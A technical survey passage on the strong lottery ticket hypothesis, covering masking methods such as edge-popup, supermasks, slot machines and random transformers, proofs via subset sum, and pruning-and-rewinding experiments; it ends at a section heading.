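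In the best-known result, a masked Wide ResNet-50 equals a trained ResNet-34. That comparison is fair in that the two networks are about the same size, but a better test of masking against training is to compare the masked Wide ResNet-50 with the same network after training, which scores 4.8 points higher. The match with ResNet-34 also depends on using signed constants as weights. With Gaussian weights, the masked network is more than five points behind ResNet-34 and about ten behind its own trained version. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of ImageNet, for which the networks they could run were less oversized than those for CIFAR-10.

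They then tested whether these subnetworks were also winning tickets by training their weights. The subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 with signed constants improved from 73.3 to 76.9 percent. A random subnetwork of the same size, which would have been useless before training, reached 76.5 percent. For ResNet-50 the figures were 73.7 and 73.5 percent. Training did improve the edge-popup subnetworks, so Arora and Teuscher's remark that they do not respond to further training is too strong. But despite starting far ahead, they ended up barely better than random subnetworks, so good performance at initialization does not explain why winning tickets train well.

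### Width, sparsity and the choice of random weights

Ramanujan and colleagues expected to find good subnetworks because there are so many candidates. If each of $S$ subnetworks independently had a probability $q$ of being good, the probability that none was good would be

$$(1-q)^S$$

If each of ten million subnetworks independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being good, the probability that none is good is about 0.00005. Real subnetworks share weights, so they are not independent. The calculation therefore motivates the idea that a good subnetwork exists but does not prove it, though mathematicians have since supplied proofs.

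If the argument is right, wider networks, which have more neurons or channels in each layer, should contain better subnetworks. On CIFAR-10, the gap between masked and trained networks did shrink as width increased, and a sufficiently wide Conv-6 with half its weights remaining matched the same network after training. A wider network also leaves more weights in the subnetwork, which could explain the gain by itself. Ramanujan and colleagues ruled this out by widening Conv-4 while keeping the number of remaining weights fixed, and found that accuracy still rose. I think this is the paper's best evidence for selection, because the subnetwork stayed the same size while the number of weights to choose from increased.

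On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, and worst near 0 and 100 percent. The untrained network is unchanged if every weight is kept, and it has too few weights to compute with if almost all are removed. The number of possible masks is also largest when half the weights remain. Winning tickets, by contrast, can work with a few percent of the weights.

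The distribution of the random weights also matters. Accuracy dropped sharply when Ramanujan and colleagues switched to a uniform distribution, or to a Gaussian whose spread was smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Enlarging the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{1/k}$, where $k$ is the fraction kept, to compensate for the removed ones made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet. This factor is about 1.8 when 30 percent of the weights remain.

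### One random network, thousands of tasks

A single random network can also contain good subnetworks for many tasks. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, used this to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its ability to do earlier ones. Their system learns a separate mask for each task over one random network whose weights are signed constants. Because these weights never change, learning a new task cannot harm performance on earlier ones.

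"Supermasks in Superposition" split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each. A single ResNet-50 with fixed random weights and a different mask for each task reached an average accuracy of 89.58 percent. The masks took up 195 megabytes, and the weights take up almost no storage because a program can regenerate them from a random seed. Training a separate network for every task gave 92.55 percent but needed about 10 gigabytes of storage.

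In a harder test, the system had to work out for itself which task an image came from. Wortsman and colleagues created up to 2,500 tasks from MNIST by shuffling the pixels of every image in a different fixed order for each task. Given an image $x$, the system first blends all $n$ masks $M^i$ in equal proportions:

$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x;\ \theta_0 \odot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i M^i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{n}$$

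The system then computes how the uncertainty of the output, measured by its entropy, would change if each mask had a slightly larger share. It picks the mask that would reduce uncertainty fastest and classifies the image with that mask alone. After 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.91 percent. Wortsman and colleagues note that the method has trouble with harder and less uniform tasks, because a network can be overconfident when it uses the wrong mask.

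The 2,500 tasks differ less than they appear to. In a fully connected network, shuffling the pixels has the same effect as shuffling the random weights attached to them, so each task amounts to the original one with a new draw of first-layer weights. The experiment is still good evidence that supermasks don't depend on one lucky draw. The ImageNet tasks are better evidence that one set of random weights can work for many different tasks, because they involve different objects. *SCoPE* (2026) applies the same idea to small reconfigurable chips, using fixed weights and an edge-popup mask for each task.

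### Choosing among random values

Selection can also mean choosing each weight from several random values, rather than keeping or removing it. *Slot Machines* (Aladago and Torresani, 2021) gives every connection a short list of $K$ random values, each with its own score. The network uses the value with the highest score, and a straight-through update like that of edge-popup adjusts the scores of all $K$ values. A network with $n$ connections then contains $K^n$ possible networks. With two values per connection, the toy network contains 16, the same as the number of masks.

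Lenet reached 97.0 percent accuracy on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2 percent with eight. On CIFAR-10, Conv-6 with eight values per connection did better than the same network with trained weights. Aladago and Torresani also tried drawing each value at random, with probabilities based on the scores, and compared both versions with the published results of the masking methods.

| Method | Lenet | Conv-2 | Conv-4 | Conv-6 |
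|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, masks by coin toss | 98.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| Ramanujan and colleagues, edge-popup | not given | 77.7% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Slot machines, values drawn by chance | 98.0% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Slot machines, highest score wins | 98.2% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 88.4% |

The training recipes differ between papers, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the deterministic version of slot machines clearly beat the random one, which supports Ramanujan and colleagues' suspicion that random selection hurts accuracy. The 78.3 percent that Zhou and colleagues obtained by training Conv-6 also seems to have been a low baseline, since edge-popup later reached 88.1 percent on the same design.

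Aladago and Torresani connected their method to masking by fixing one of each connection's two values at zero, so the algorithm had to either keep the random weight or remove it. Conv-6 then kept 51 percent of its weights and reached 76 percent accuracy, compared with 83 percent when both values were random. Being able to choose between two random weights seems to help more than being able to remove one. As the number of values grows, however, choosing among them becomes more like setting the weight freely, so such a search may itself be a form of training.

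Unlike edge-popup subnetworks, slot machines made good starting points for further training. Conv-4 and Conv-6 ended up more accurate than the same networks trained from scratch with the same total compute. VGG-19 improved from 91.7 to 92.1 percent accuracy but stayed below the 92.6 percent that ordinary training reached.

### Random transformers

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) looked for supermasks in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They reused a single random layer throughout the stack, with a different mask at each position. This worked about as well as giving each position its own random weights.

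Shen and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. With half the weights remaining, the masked network scored 29.45 on a small German-to-English dataset and 17.29 on a larger English-to-German one. Trained transformers scored 34.66 and 27.51. The abstract reports higher figures, 98 and 92 percent of the trained models' scores, but these depend on making the random layer twice as wide and using embedding layers from trained models. Embedding layers convert words to numbers and back, and using trained ones means that not every weight in the network was random. For the smaller dataset, Shen and colleagues trained a complete translation model and took its embeddings.

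Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, applied edge-popup to random versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in three sizes, using text from Wikipedia. Their main result is an existence proof for transformers, which assumes unusually large values for the weights that determine how strongly each word draws on the others. When they enlarged those weights by the factor in the proof, about 2.8, the masked models' loss fell and approached that of trained models. The best factor was close to this value in all three sizes. These models are small by current standards, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a large one.

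*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trains only the embedding layers and leaves the middle layers random and unmasked. Otsuka and colleagues cite work showing that random transformers can solve toy tasks accurately when they are wide enough. Random layers can thus be useful without a mask if the trained layers around them learn to use them.

### Better ways to search

Newer methods mostly try to improve the search for a mask. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* replaces the hard choice between 0 and 1 with a gate that can be partly open:

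$$z = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Adam, a common variant of SGD, adjusts $\mu$, while $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise at each step. Between 0 and 1 the gate has an ordinary gradient, so the method doesn't need the straight-through estimator. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the network towards sparsity. With the paper's setting of $\sigma = 0.5$, a gate with $\mu = 0.5$ is at least partly open 84 percent of the time. A gate with $\mu = -0.5$ is at least partly open only 16 percent of the time, but it can still recover. At the end, the method removes the noise and keeps the weights for which $\mu$ is positive.

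On CIFAR-10, a masked random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88 percent accuracy with 9.5 percent of its weights. The paper reports that edge-popup needed 50 percent of the weights for the same accuracy. One vision transformer reached 76 percent with 10 percent of its weights, and another, Swin-T, reached 80 percent with half of its weights. Swin-T reaches 87.26 percent when trained.

Some of the paper's other comparisons overstate how much the new method improves on earlier work. It presents its transformer results as the first of their kind, although Shen and colleagues had found supermasks in translation transformers five years earlier. It reports 96 percent accuracy on MNIST and lists only one earlier masking result, 85 percent, but Zhou and colleagues had reached 98 percent in 2019 with a network of the same size.

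*Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) also found sparser masks by avoiding random sampling. Its method, continuous sparsification, reached 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 while keeping a quarter or less of the weights in a six-layer convolutional network. A method based on that of Zhou and colleagues found no competitive masks that kept fewer than half the weights.

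Another difficulty with edge-popup is that someone must decide in advance how many weights to keep in each layer. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, calculate that a network with only 950 weights in three layers allows over 18 million combinations of these counts. When they varied the counts for a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent.

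Their remedy adds a dummy score for every real one and keeps the top half of the combined list. A layer with four weights has eight scores, and the method keeps the highest four. If three of those are dummies, only one real weight remains, so each layer can end up with a different sparsity. When Christopherson and colleagues set a target of 10 percent of the weights, the method reached 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 77.7 percent for edge-popup, but it kept 18.7 percent of the weights. In a run that did keep 10 percent, it reached 78.0 percent accuracy, almost the same as edge-popup. Its main advantage is therefore that it avoids the search for good settings. Because edge-popup's results vary widely, a failed search is weak evidence that a random network has no good subnetwork.

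## Proofs that large random networks contain good subnetworks

Searches such as edge-popup show that some random networks contain good subnetworks for some tasks, but not how large a random network must be before it almost certainly contains one. Ramanujan and colleagues argued that a wide enough random layer will contain close copies of any desired neurons, but they did not calculate how wide it must be. Mathematicians have done this since 2020, and their best estimates have fallen from extremely large to modest.

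### The strong hypothesis as a theorem

The theorems compare two networks. The target network $F$ can be any network of a given size, for example one that someone has already trained. It has $l$ layers with at most $d$ neurons in each. The other network is larger and has random weights $\theta_0$, usually spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the strong lottery ticket hypothesis becomes

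$$\Pr\Big[\,\exists\, m:\ \sup_{\|x\|\le 1}\big\|f(x;\,m\odot\theta_0)-F(x)\big\|\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

In words, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some mask $m$ brings the random network's output within $\varepsilon$ of the target's on every input of length 1 or less. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the subnetwork is about as accurate as the target, even though its weights were never trained.

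The limit on inputs is necessary because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, and therefore the error. Most of the proofs also assume that no layer of the target increases the norm of the vector passing through it, so that errors in early layers don't grow on the way to the output. The remaining question is how wide the random network must be for given $d$, $l$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

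### Copying a single neuron

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof. It starts with one target neuron, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d)$. A mask can keep or remove a random weight but can't adjust it, so a direct random connection from $x_1$ will almost never have the right weight $w_1$. The proof therefore places a layer of random hidden neurons between the inputs and the output. Each route through this layer multiplies the input by two random weights, and a wide layer provides many such products.

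Each hidden neuron also applies a ReLU, so a single route passes only positive or only negative inputs. Two routes can handle both, because

$$wx = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-wx)$$

The mask for one neuron then follows from these steps:

1. For input $x_i$, find a hidden neuron with a positive outgoing weight whose two weights multiply to about $w_i$.
2. Find another hidden neuron with a negative outgoing weight whose two weights also multiply to about $w_i$.
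3. Remove every other incoming weight of these two neurons.
4. Do the same for the other inputs, and remove the hidden neurons that are left over.

To copy a weight of 0.37, for example, the first neuron could have an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.74, and the second could have −0.5 and −0.74. At $x=2$ only the first neuron contributes, giving 0.74, and at $x=-2$ only the second contributes, giving −0.74. Both results equal $0.37x$.

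The errors of the $d$ weights add up, so each product must be accurate to about $\varepsilon/d$. A random hidden neuron meets this requirement with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon/d$, so a layer much wider than $d/\varepsilon$ almost certainly contains a suitable pair for each input. Repeating the construction for every neuron copies a whole layer, and stacking the copies gives the whole network. Each target layer takes up two random layers, so the random network needs $2l$ layers.

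The subnetwork has only a constant factor more weights than the target, but the random network around it is enormous. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, give its width as about $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$, leaving out logarithmic factors. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, calculated that for a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the bound allows for up to $2\times10^{15}$ random neurons per target weight. Ramanujan and colleagues, by contrast, had matched a trained ResNet-34 with a masked network only a few times larger.

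### Adding up random numbers

Malach and colleagues look for a single random product close to each target weight and discard the rest. Pensia and colleagues instead approximate each weight with a sum of several products, including ones the first method would discard. This works because a neuron adds up everything it receives, so several routes from the same input can act together as one weight.

Suppose that the target weight is 0.37 and that eight routes have the products

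$$0.62,\ -0.41,\ 0.15,\ -0.88,\ 0.33,\ 0.71,\ -0.27,\ 0.09$$

The best single number is 0.33, which misses by 0.04. The best pair, $0.62-0.27$, misses by 0.02, and the best three, $0.62-0.41+0.15$, miss by 0.01. Five of the numbers hit the target exactly:

$$0.71+0.62-0.88-0.41+0.33=0.37$$

Eight numbers offer only eight candidates if the mask must keep one, but $2^8=256$ if it may keep any subset. Choosing the subset whose sum comes closest to a target is called the subset sum problem. The computer scientist George Lueker proved in 1998 that with random numbers it almost always has a good solution. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, there is a constant $C$ such that

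$$n\ \ge\ C\log\frac{2}{\min(\varepsilon,\delta)}$$

is enough to guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every number between −0.5 and 0.5 lies within $\varepsilon$ of the sum of some subset.

### Why a logarithm is enough

Counting subset sums shows why the answer could be a logarithm. Each sum covers the targets within $\varepsilon$ of it, an interval of width $2\varepsilon$, so covering everything from −1 to 1 takes at least $1/\varepsilon$ sums. Since $n$ numbers have $2^n$ subset sums, $n$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. An error of at most 0.01 requires at least seven numbers, compared with at least 100 if each target must have a single number within 0.01 of it.

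The count gives only a minimum, because the sums could bunch together and leave gaps. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, show that this rarely happens, using a version of Lueker's argument for whole numbers. Let $p_t$ be the share of the target range that the subset sums of the first $t$ numbers cover. When a new number $X$ arrives, a target $z$ becomes reachable if $z-X$ was reachable before. In effect, the new number adds a second copy of the covered region, shifted by $X$. Some of the copy lands on ground that is already covered and some falls outside the range, but on average

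$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}]\ \ge\ p_t+\frac{p_t}{4}\,(1-p_t)$$

While less than half the range is covered, $1-p_t$ is greater than one half, so each new number increases the covered share by at least an eighth of its current value on average. This growth compounds, so the covered share rises from about $\varepsilon$ to one half in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. After that, the uncovered share shrinks by at least an eighth on average at each step, and the remaining gaps become too narrow to matter after a further number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

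Averages don't rule out a long unlucky run, so Kumar and colleagues also show that during the first phase, whatever has happened so far, the next number has at least a one in fifteen chance of enlarging the covered region by at least a sixteenth. The chance of too few such enlargements falls exponentially with the number of steps.

These guaranteed rates are very conservative. *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz, 2022) solved 100,000 random problems with 15 numbers each by trying every subset. The best subset missed its target by 0.0006 on average, and by more than 0.01 in only 0.3 percent of cases.

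### From one weight to a whole network

Pensia and colleagues apply Lueker's theorem to products of two random weights. The theorem applies even though these products are not uniformly distributed, because it holds for any distribution that contains a uniform component, including the common bell-shaped ones.

A target neuron with $d$ weights needs each of them to be accurate to $\varepsilon/d$. That takes about $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ routes per weight and $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ hidden neurons in all. A layer of $d$ such neurons might seem to need $d$ times as many, but the neurons can share. Every hidden neuron has its own random connection to each neuron in the next layer, so each of these can keep a different subset of connections from the same hidden neurons. The width therefore stays the same. In a network of $l$ layers, each layer may contribute only $\varepsilon/l$ to the error, and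 the subset sum problems for all the weights must succeed at once. Both requirements only enlarge the quantity inside the logarithm, and the result is

$$\text{width}=O\!\left(d\,\log\frac{dl}{\min(\varepsilon,\delta)}\right),\qquad \text{depth}=2l$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the width in Malach and colleagues' bound. In the new one, it adds at most a fixed number of random neurons for each neuron in a target layer.

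Pensia and colleagues tested the method on a trained network with 500 hidden neurons, which classified 97.19 percent of MNIST digits correctly. They gave each of its 397,000 weights about 21 random numbers and used a program to find the best subset for each weight. The network built from these subsets had the same accuracy as the original. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

They also prove that no random network can do much better. A network with $N$ weights has at most $2^N$ subnetworks. To come within $\varepsilon$ of every linear function with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs that doesn't lengthen its input, a collection of networks must have at least $\frac12\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d^2}$ members. Therefore

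$$2^N\ \ge\ \frac12\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\ \ge\ d^2\log_2\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}-1$$

Approximating a one-layer target to within $\varepsilon$ by masking a random two-layer network requires a width of at least a constant times $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The upper bound is $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$, so the two differ only by the $d$ inside the logarithm. The lower bound holds for any distribution of the random weights, because each mask entry is a yes-or-no choice and specifying one target weight to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ such choices. For deeper targets, it is not yet known whether the upper bound can be improved.

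Orseau and colleagues independently proved a logarithmic bound at about the same time. They build each target weight from pieces similar to its binary digits. For example, 0.37 is close to $\frac14+\frac1{16}+\frac1{32}+\frac1{64}+\frac1{128}$. Evenly spread random numbers are rarely as small as the last of these pieces, so the proof draws weights from a distribution in which small values are much more common. For the ten-layer example, it needs at most 630 random neurons per target weight instead of $2\times10^{15}$. Without the assumption that layers don't lengthen their inputs, the figure rises only to 2,450. Orseau and colleagues conjectured that evenly spread weights would also work, and Pensia and colleagues proved it, with a width smaller by a factor of $d$.

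### One random network for every target

Malach and colleagues' theorem fixes the target first and then draws the random network. Pensia and colleagues prove something stronger. Lueker's theorem covers every number in the range at once, so a single draw of random weights can serve all targets:

$$\Pr\Big[\,\forall F\in\mathcal F\ \ \exists\, m:\ \sup_{\|x\|\le1}\big\|f(x;\,m\odot\theta_0)-F(x)\big\|\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

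$\mathcal F$ is the set of all target networks with the given layer sizes whose layers don't increase the norm of their inputs. If the random draw succeeds, a single random network contains a close copy of every target in $\mathcal F$, each under its own mask. The masked ResNet-50 that handled 100 different ImageNet tasks is a practical example of the same effect.

The set $\mathcal F$ includes networks that recognize dogs, networks that label every dog as a cat, and networks that give meaningless answers. The theorem applies equally to all of them, so the existence of a subnetwork that solves a useful task does not show that the random network's initial weights favoured that task.

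Malach and colleagues also conclude that pruning a large enough random network can approximate any continuous function on a limited range of inputs. This follows because a large enough neural network can approximate any such function, and pruning can copy any network. The toy network of four weights had no mask for returning $3x$ because its only useful route contributed $0.99x$. A wider network could combine several routes whose contributions add up to $3x$.

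### Why the best mask is hard to find

A proof that a good mask exists doesn't provide a practical way to find it. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can always find the best one. Their argument relies on an earlier result that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best two-layer ReLU network for every dataset. They prove that, for any given two-layer network, a wide enough random three-layer network almost certainly contains a close copy. An efficient algorithm that always found the best mask would therefore almost certainly find a network about as good as the best two-layer one, which contradicts the earlier result.

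Ordinary training faces the same worst-case obstacle and still works well on real data, so this result does not show that searching for masks is harder than training weights. Orseau and colleagues make a similar comparison using networks whose inputs and weights take only two values, and conclude that "Pruning is as hard as learning." A random network of this kind needs only about twice as many weights as the target, yet its masks can still represent exponentially many functions.

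The subset sum problem is also hard in general, but the cases that arise here are small. Using weights with limited precision, Kumar and colleagues solved the problems for a network the size of ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, in about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. This calculation requires knowing each target weight in advance. Without the target weights, a search has to use training data, as edge-popup does, and has no comparable guarantee.

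Christopherson and colleagues note that the theorems also don't specify how many weights to keep in each layer, a setting edge-popup requires. Pensia and colleagues found that edge-popup's accuracy varied with the layout of the random network, even between layouts that had about the same number of weights and should be able to approximate about equally well. In an earlier experiment, Jonas Fischer and Burkholz hid good sparse subnetworks in random networks and tested whether algorithms could recover them. Natale, Ferré and colleagues cite it in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) as evidence that sparse solutions usually exist for common tasks and that the limitation lies in the search algorithms.

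### Removing neurons and removing weights

The proofs so far depend on removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that removing only whole neurons is much weaker, at least in networks with one hidden layer. In those networks, it is equivalent to a random features model, in which the hidden neurons keep their random incoming weights and training adjusts only the outgoing weights.

One direction of the equivalence is easy to show, because a random features model can imitate removing a neuron by setting its outgoing weight to zero. In the other direction, a very wide random network contains many neurons whose random outgoing weights happen to be close to the values training would have chosen. Keeping the right ones and rescaling the output makes the loss as small as the random features model's, although the network may have to be polynomially wider.

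Random features cannot closely approximate a single ReLU neuron, even on Gaussian inputs, unless the number of features or the size of the outgoing weights grows exponentially with the input dimension. Pruning whole neurons from a random network has the same limitation. Pruning individual weights does not, and can closely approximate the neuron starting from a random network of polynomial size.

Neuron pruning can only keep or remove a neuron, whereas weight pruning can also change which inputs it responds to. For example, if a hidden neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1+0.7x_2)$, weight pruning can turn it into $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7x_2)$. With hundreds of inputs, a random neuron almost never responds to the right combination, so being able to remove individual incoming weights becomes essential.

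Pruning in larger blocks, called structured pruning, is still attractive because ordinary chips gain little speed from scattered zeros. Arthur da Cunha, Francesco D'Amore and Emanuele Natale proved in *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) that random convolutional networks also contain good subnetworks under structured pruning. The random network must then be polynomially larger than the target, whereas the logarithmic bounds apply to pruning individual weights.

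### Convolutional, equivariant and attention networks

The earliest proofs covered only fully connected networks. In 2022, da Cunha, Natale and Viennot extended them to convolutional networks, but only for positive inputs, which excludes many standard ways of preparing images. Burkholz removed this restriction and also covered residual networks such as ResNet-18 and a wide range of activation functions besides ReLU.

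Burkholz also reduced the depth from $2l$ to $l+1$. The original construction uses every second layer to produce several versions of each signal for the next layer to select from. Burkholz builds each target channel several times, so the next layer already has those versions. Only the first layer still needs an extra one, because the input data come in a single version. The resulting subnetwork has many more weights than the target. In a test based on a ResNet-22 trained on CIFAR-10, the target had about 31,000 weights and an accuracy of 80.68 percent. The subnetwork reached 80.32 percent with 1.06 million weights, 34 times as many as the target. To save time, Burkholz drew the approximation errors in this test from the results of the 15-number experiments instead of solving a separate problem for every weight.

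Ferbach, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework For Proving The Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, extended the theorem to equivariant networks, whose outputs change in a corresponding way when their inputs undergo certain transformations. For example, rotating an image rotates the feature map that a rotation-equivariant network computes from it. Removing arbitrary weights would usually destroy this property, so Ferbach and colleagues write each layer as a weighted sum of fixed equivariant building blocks and prune the weights in that sum. The random network again needs twice the target's depth and only a logarithmic factor more width. Fully connected and convolutional networks are special cases.

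For transformers, the obstacle was the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word draws on the others. It multiplies each word's list of numbers $x_i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and every word's list by a key matrix $W_K$, then compares the results. With $X$ standing for all the words' lists, the comparison, apart from a scaling factor, is

$$(x_i^\top W_Q)(XW_K)^\top=x_i^\top\,(W_QW_K^\top)\,X^\top$$

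A mask on one random matrix can't turn it into an arbitrary $W_Q$. Otsuka and colleagues noticed that only the product of the two matrices matters. The random network already has two matrices here with nothing between them, so they can play the same role as the two random layers in Pensia and colleagues' proof. The matrices that produce the attention mechanism's output form another pair. Random attention therefore needs no extra layers. With $H$ attention units working in parallel and $d$ numbers per word, it needs hidden lists of length

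$$n=O\!\left(d\,\log\frac{H\,d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This length does not depend on how many words the input contains. In small tests on artificial data, the error fell roughly as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the length of each hidden list, so adding about 12 numbers to each list halved the error. Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to whole transformers, but only those without the normalization layers that practical models use to keep signals at a steady scale.

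Computers store each weight with limited precision, as one of a finite set of values. Researchers had proved versions of the theorem for such weights since 2021, and in July 2026 Kumar and colleagues strengthened these results and united them with those for unlimited precision. If neighbouring values are a distance $q$ apart, the logarithmic factor becomes

$$\log\frac{1+q}{\varepsilon+q}$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the familiar $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With limited precision, $\varepsilon$ can be exactly zero, which leaves $\log(1+1/q)$. A large enough random network then contains exact copies of all the target's weights. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the random network grows, whereas in an earlier result for exact copies it fell only polynomially.

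### How sparse the subnetwork can be

Natale and colleagues show that when the random network is as small as Pensia and colleagues' theorem allows, good masks must keep a constant share of its weights, so the subnetworks are not sparse in the usual sense. This is because a network that small has barely enough masks for all the targets, and the very sparse masks alone are too few. In Malach and colleagues' construction, by contrast, the subnetwork is about the size of the target, but the random network is enormous.

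Natale and colleagues connect the two cases by asking for subsets of a fixed size. For targets with $l$ layers of width $d$ and a share $\kappa$ of the weights remaining, the random network needs a number of weights of the order of

$$\frac{d^2\log^2(l d^2/\varepsilon)}{H_2(\kappa)},\qquad H_2(\kappa)=-\kappa\log_2\kappa-(1-\kappa)\log_2(1-\kappa)$$

The binary entropy $H_2$ measures how many different masks are possible at a given sparsity. It equals 1 when half the weights remain and falls towards 0 as the mask becomes sparser. The formula gives the following sizes, relative to a mask that keeps half the weights.

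| Weights removed | Weights remaining | Size of random network | Size of subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 1% | 12 | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 88 | 0.18 |

A larger random network can thus contain a smaller solution, but the reductions in size quickly diminish as the network grows. Natale and colleagues also prove a lower bound within a logarithmic factor of their upper bound, so some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. This trade-off fits the finding that edge-popup works best at moderate sparsity. Winning tickets can be much sparser, probably because training still adjusts the weights that remain.

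### What the theorems leave out

Each of these proofs starts with a target network and constructs a mask to fit it. Using the construction directly would therefore require a network that already solved the task. Kumar and colleagues call the target "merely a proof artifact", meaning that in practice nobody knows it in advance. The theorems show which functions masks can produce, but not how to find the right mask from data.

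The theorems also don't describe gradient descent, so they give no reason to expect SGD to strengthen the good subnetwork's connections or weaken the rest. Natale and colleagues point out that the strong hypothesis could be proved because it removes the need to analyze training.

Orseau and colleagues nevertheless ask, "could the most important task of gradient descent be pruning?" They suggest that SGD might first drive unneeded weights to zero, bringing the network close to a good solution, and then slightly adjust the remaining weights. This is possible in principle because their theorem shows that a large random network contains suitable subnetworks. But the theorem would still hold if SGD used none of them and built its solution by changing every weight.

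## Rewinding and stability: the case that weights must first be built

Iterative magnitude pruning can test the construction view. If training has to build the useful weights, masking a large network's initial weights should leave a subnetwork with no particular advantage, while masking its weights after a little training should leave one that learns well. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups found this pattern in standard image classifiers.

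### Tickets fail in standard networks

Frankle and Carbin had failed to find winning tickets in VGG-19 and ResNet-18 at the usual learning rate. Zhuang Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found the same problem in two other networks. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest weights all at once, and trained the remaining weights from either their original initial values or new random ones. The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent.

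| Learning rate | Network | Dense network | Weights remaining | Original initial weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | VGG-16 | 93.76 | 5% | 93.18 | 93.05 |
| 0.1 | ResNet-50 | 93.48 | 20% | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| 0.01 | VGG-16 | 92.69 | 5% | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| 0.01 | ResNet-50 | 91.06 | 20% | 90.92 | 89.71 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the usual choice for these networks, the original weights gave no real advantage. The differences of 0.13 and 0.14 points were no larger than the variation between runs.

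Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, tried larger tasks, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a transformer. They gradually removed between 50 and 98 percent of the weights during training, then kept the resulting masks and restarted the sparse networks from their original initial weights. The restarted networks never regained their earlier accuracy. New random weights did no better, even with twice as many training steps.

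Lack of capacity cannot explain this failure. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 that lost 80 percent of its weights during training reached 76.52 percent accuracy, almost the same as the dense network's 76.69 percent. But Gale and colleagues did not use repeated rounds of pruning and resetting, which had found the smallest tickets in earlier work, so their masks may have been poor for this purpose.

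Frankle and colleagues later ran the lottery ticket experiment with both controls (a random mask and new random weights). They used iterative pruning on CIFAR-10 and, to save computing time, one-shot pruning on ImageNet.

| Network | Dense network | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10, 16.8% remaining) | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10, 1.5% remaining) | 93.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
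| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

The tickets were two to three points less accurate than the dense networks, and new weights did about as well as the original ones. In VGG-16, the ticket's mask did better than a random mask, but it worked just as well with new weights as with the original ones. The ResNet-20 in this table is the design that Frankle and Carbin mistakenly called Resnet-18.

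### Rewinding to step k

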